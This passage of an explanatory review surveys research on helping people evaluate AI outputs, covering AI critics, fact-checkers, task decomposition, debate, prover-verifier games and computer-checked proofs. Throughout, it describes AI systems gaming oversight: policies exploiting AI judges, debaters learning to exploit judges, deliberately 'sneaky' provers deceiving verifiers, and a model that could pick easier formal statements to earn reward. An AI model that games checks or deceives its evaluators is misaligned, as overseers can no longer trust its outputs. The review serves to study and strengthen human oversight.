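Two studies compare experts' first impressions of research ideas with their judgments after someone had carried the ideas out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited over 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human experts'.

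In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or an AI. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

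The original reviewers judged only written proposals, so they couldn't see whether the methods would work. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, so differences in skill between the researchers who carried them out probably don't explain the reversal. The AI ideas date from 2024, and a current model's ideas might hold up better. The studies provide no false positive rate, because a disappointing idea is not the same as a wrong answer.

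Together with the First Proof results, they suggest that experts judge AI work better when somebody has worked through it than when they rely on how it reads. The comparison with Kabir and colleagues' programmers is looser because the mathematicians also had more time, deeper expertise and a correct proof beside them. To separate these advantages, researchers would need the same experts to judge the same wrong answers twice, first after a quick reading and then after reconstructing the argument. They could then repeat the comparison with answers from a model trained on the experts' quick judgments, where the difference between the quick and careful judgments should be largest.

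## Time, tools and AI critics as help for evaluators

An evaluator may accept a wrong answer because they cannot recognize the error, or because they lack the time, sources or tools to find it. If the second is the bigger problem, a developer might do better to give ordinary evaluators these resources than to recruit experts.

### More time and better sources

Most readers got QuALITY's harder questions wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the passage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that readers with no time limit answered 89% of them correctly. Choosing questions that hurried readers had missed exaggerates the benefit of time, but the result suggests that these questions depend more on reading the passage than on specialist knowledge.

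Reference material can also make up for some lack of ability, at least in AI graders. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, then had six AI models grade proofs from the same collection. With no reference material, all six scored too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With a marking scheme that listed the steps worth points, the small model o4-mini missed the experts' scores by 1.2 points on average, while the stronger GPT-5 missed them by 1.7 points without a scheme. But the older GPT-4o missed by 1.8 points even with the scheme, so the scheme did not make up for every difference in ability. The experts had used the same schemes, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement about how to award points.

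### Splitting an answer into parts

The trained policy in the 2024 experiment wrote wrong programs with few helper functions, and at least one evaluator gave up trying to follow the code. Three of the same researchers had also studied a possible remedy. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. As an aid, GPT-4 took a problem and a faulty program and rewrote the program as short functions, with a description of what each one should do. It was guided by examples of decompositions that had helped or hindered earlier programmers. The new version had to give the same outputs on the test cases, so the faults remained.

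Eleven of the programmers were experts who could solve the hardest class of problems on the practice site LeetCode, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty. The table shows the share of programs that passed every test after repair.

| | Original program | Decomposed program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
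| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts with the aid did slightly better than experts without it, so the aid could substitute for expertise on this task. Expertise was still useful, because experts led non-experts by 26.7 points both with and without the aid. Both groups spent more than an hour on unaided repairs, so time alone did not close the gap.

Decomposition helped most on hard problems, partly because it made a program's overall plan visible. One faulty program treated a set of doors as independent, although the doors in the problem affected one another. Once the program had a separate function for a single door, a programmer could spot this mistake before reading the details.

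Every program in the test was faulty, and the programmers were asked to repair it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure a false positive rate, and an evaluator who doesn't know whether a program contains an error might find tidy functions reassuring. People's guesses about which decompositions would help were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of earlier repairs. A developer therefore can't choose a good decomposition by asking evaluators which one looks clearer.

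Barkallah and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematical proofs. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module separately. In one competition proof, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly inferred from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. The error is easier to notice when the premise and the conclusion appear together.

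In 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, this method found more of the errors than asking a model to check the whole text did. But the rewriting can change the proof, and a checker would then judge a different argument from the original. An optional step compares the two versions, but it also relies on a language model. The researchers tested the modules on AI checkers, not human referees.

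### Written critiques

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and comments on particular passages of the answer. For example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but the program only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. A critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who missed this flaw can confirm it in a minute by testing a folder called "/safedir2".

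McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained this critic, CriticGPT, at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that they knew where the errors were. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings with RLHF.

Contractors who reviewed code without help caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT or even ordinary ChatGPT, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

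Contractors who started from the critic's comments and could edit them wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than the critic's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore helped largely by removing false alarms, which takes enough knowledge to tell a real bug from an imaginary one.

As an invented example, suppose a critic reports a bug in 40 of 50 wrong programs and in 20 of 50 right ones. An evaluator who believes every report accepts only 10 of the wrong programs, a false positive rate of 20%, but also rejects 40% of the right ones. An evaluator who can test each report can catch the same wrong programs without rejecting the right ones. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more spurious ones, and they did not know which balance would be best for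 RLHF.

The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second evaluator who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second evaluators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the first figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged. A lower rating also doesn't prove that the criticism was right.

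A critic trained on approval can become misleading, since raters may rate a persuasive account of an imaginary bug highly. The inserted bugs partly guarded against this, because raters knew what a good critique should find. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

### Evidence, verdicts and warnings

Help can give evaluators a verdict or only the material for reaching their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of human involvement.

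In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online, who could search the web, judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had little confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

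Raters who saw only the AI fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence were right on 79.3% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, they were right on 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though they saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken.

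The best kind of help also depended on the raters' skill. In a later round, more practiced raters from the same pool had an unaided accuracy of 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than they were alone. Help that suits novices can therefore make better evaluators less accurate, at least on questions where the AI is weak.

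A warning cue indicates when to be careful without supporting a particular answer, so it gives an evaluator less to defer to. In Qazi and colleagues' June 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, three of which had planted errors in the AI's advice. Cues from other models about the advice's accuracy improved the physicians' performance by 7.6 points. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. The physicians still had to use their own medical knowledge to find the right diagnosis. Other models may detect hand-planted errors more easily than errors from a policy trained to evade their detection.

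### Debate between two advisers

In a debate, two people or two models defend opposite answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser defends an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is a harsh version of RLHF, where one model is trained to win approval whether or not its answer is true.

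Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge QuALITY questions. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. The debaters' advantage over the judge was therefore access to the text, not deeper knowledge or better reasoning.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and an AI model selected the most persuasive one. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

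| | Who argued | Who judged | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

In the earlier study, debate did not help judges when GPT-4 made the arguments, probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants were better at this, and those who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

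Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they optimized the arguments, which few studies of human or AI judges have done. As a single adviser's arguments became more persuasive to an AI judge, arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The selection argument predicts this result for training on approval. When two advisers debated, more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more. The most capable AI judge was also the most accurate at every level of debating skill.

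Human judges also differed in skill. The best two in Michael and colleagues' study made no mistakes in 36 debates, though selecting them after seeing the results exaggerates their ability. In 38% of the wrong judgments, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Training could reduce both kinds of mistake. In 46%, however, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so even a better judge could not have seen it.

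Both studies relied on confirmed quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Later experiments on real-world topics found weaker results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies in which opposing arguments or guided research gave no overall advantage over consulting a model freely. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

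Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 non-experts as judges for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, however, there were probably only about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference in final accuracy. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges did not improve it.

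Among AI judges with no implanted prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

Debate can also supply the reward during training. Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to exploit an AI judge of single answers, but they found less reward hacking when they trained with debate. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate and the other methods tested all became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate is also limited in practice because users usually have only one model's answer to review, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive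 Proof* (2026) notes.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train the model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A "prover" wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scored how likely each was to be right.

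In each round, the researchers used the known answers to train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover to write solutions that convinced the verifier, rewarding correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier's next round of training included the new solutions from both roles.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. After training with the prover-verifier game, the model's helpful solutions were correct more often than before training, and people judged them about as well. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

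The sneaky solutions are a rare test of how well people judge answers trained to pass a checker, although the checker was a small model and the researchers intended the deception. The contractors caught fewer of these solutions in later rounds, as the errors became subtler. They probably knew enough mathematics for such problems, so the short time limit may have hindered them more than a lack of knowledge. Kirchner and colleagues caution that the human evaluation was a pilot with design flaws, and it did not compare people of different ability.

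The researchers compared verifiers of different sizes. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, attackers found no way to exploit it after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. A more capable checker may therefore offer less protection if it is too similar to the model it checks.

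### Computer-checked proof

In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Acceptance no longer depends on a reader's impression, so confident wording, length and impressive citations make no difference. Barkallah and colleagues explain that such proofs are easy to check because every symbol has one meaning and every part states its premises and conclusion.

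On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 working years.

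Looking for an unfamiliar style would have been a poor alternative way to find mistakes. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Fable 5.1's proofs averaged 702 words, compared with 314 in a standard English translation. About 40% of the AI proofs' citations were to definitions and other basic assumptions, against 13% in the human proofs. Yet an automated check found no errors in the two newest models' proofs, so their unfamiliar style was not a sign of mistakes.

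The computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from a known family, have real part ½. If a formal version mistakenly covered only zeros with real part greater than 1, it would be trivially true, because the function has no zeros there, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

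Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to check the statement and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. But that person only has to read the statement and its definitions, not the whole proof. The statement also has to be set independently of the model, because a model rewarded for proofs that pass the check could otherwise earn its reward by choosing an easier statement.

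Many answers have no such proof. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 lacked a complete one, and nobody knows how to state formally what makes medical advice good or an interpretation of a story correct.

### When the aid has the same blind spot

Apart from extra time and formal proof, most of these aids rely on other language models, which may share the policy's errors or the evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator accepts 30% of wrong answers and a critic overlooks 20%. If their misses are independent and the evaluator acts on every valid criticism, only 6% of wrong answers get past both. If the critic overlooks only answers that the evaluator would also accept, 20% get past both. Errors among the nine leading models were so correlated that their votes were worth about two independent ones, which suggests that adding more AI critics may help less than their number implies.

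Even if the evaluator and the critic miss errors independently, a policy trained on the aided evaluator's approval is rewarded for the errors that both miss, so the original 6% can become a larger share of its wrong answers. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. They write that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques for the human evaluators, but that it was too expensive.

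People and AI models make partly different mistakes. On the sentences that Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged with 60.5% accuracy, the majority vote of unaided people was 71.3% accurate. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people who saw its evidence decided the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Developers can also train checkers on attacks, as in the prover-verifier game, or give an opposing debater a reason to expose what the evaluator missed. These defenses make exploitation harder but don't always prevent it, as the debaters who learned to exploit their judge show.

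Another reply is to base the help on something that persuasion can't change, such as a test result or a confirmed quotation. This would have exposed the invented Australian estimate in the argument about open-access publishing, but not the argument that the Belphins were aliens, because that argument rested on a genuine quotation.
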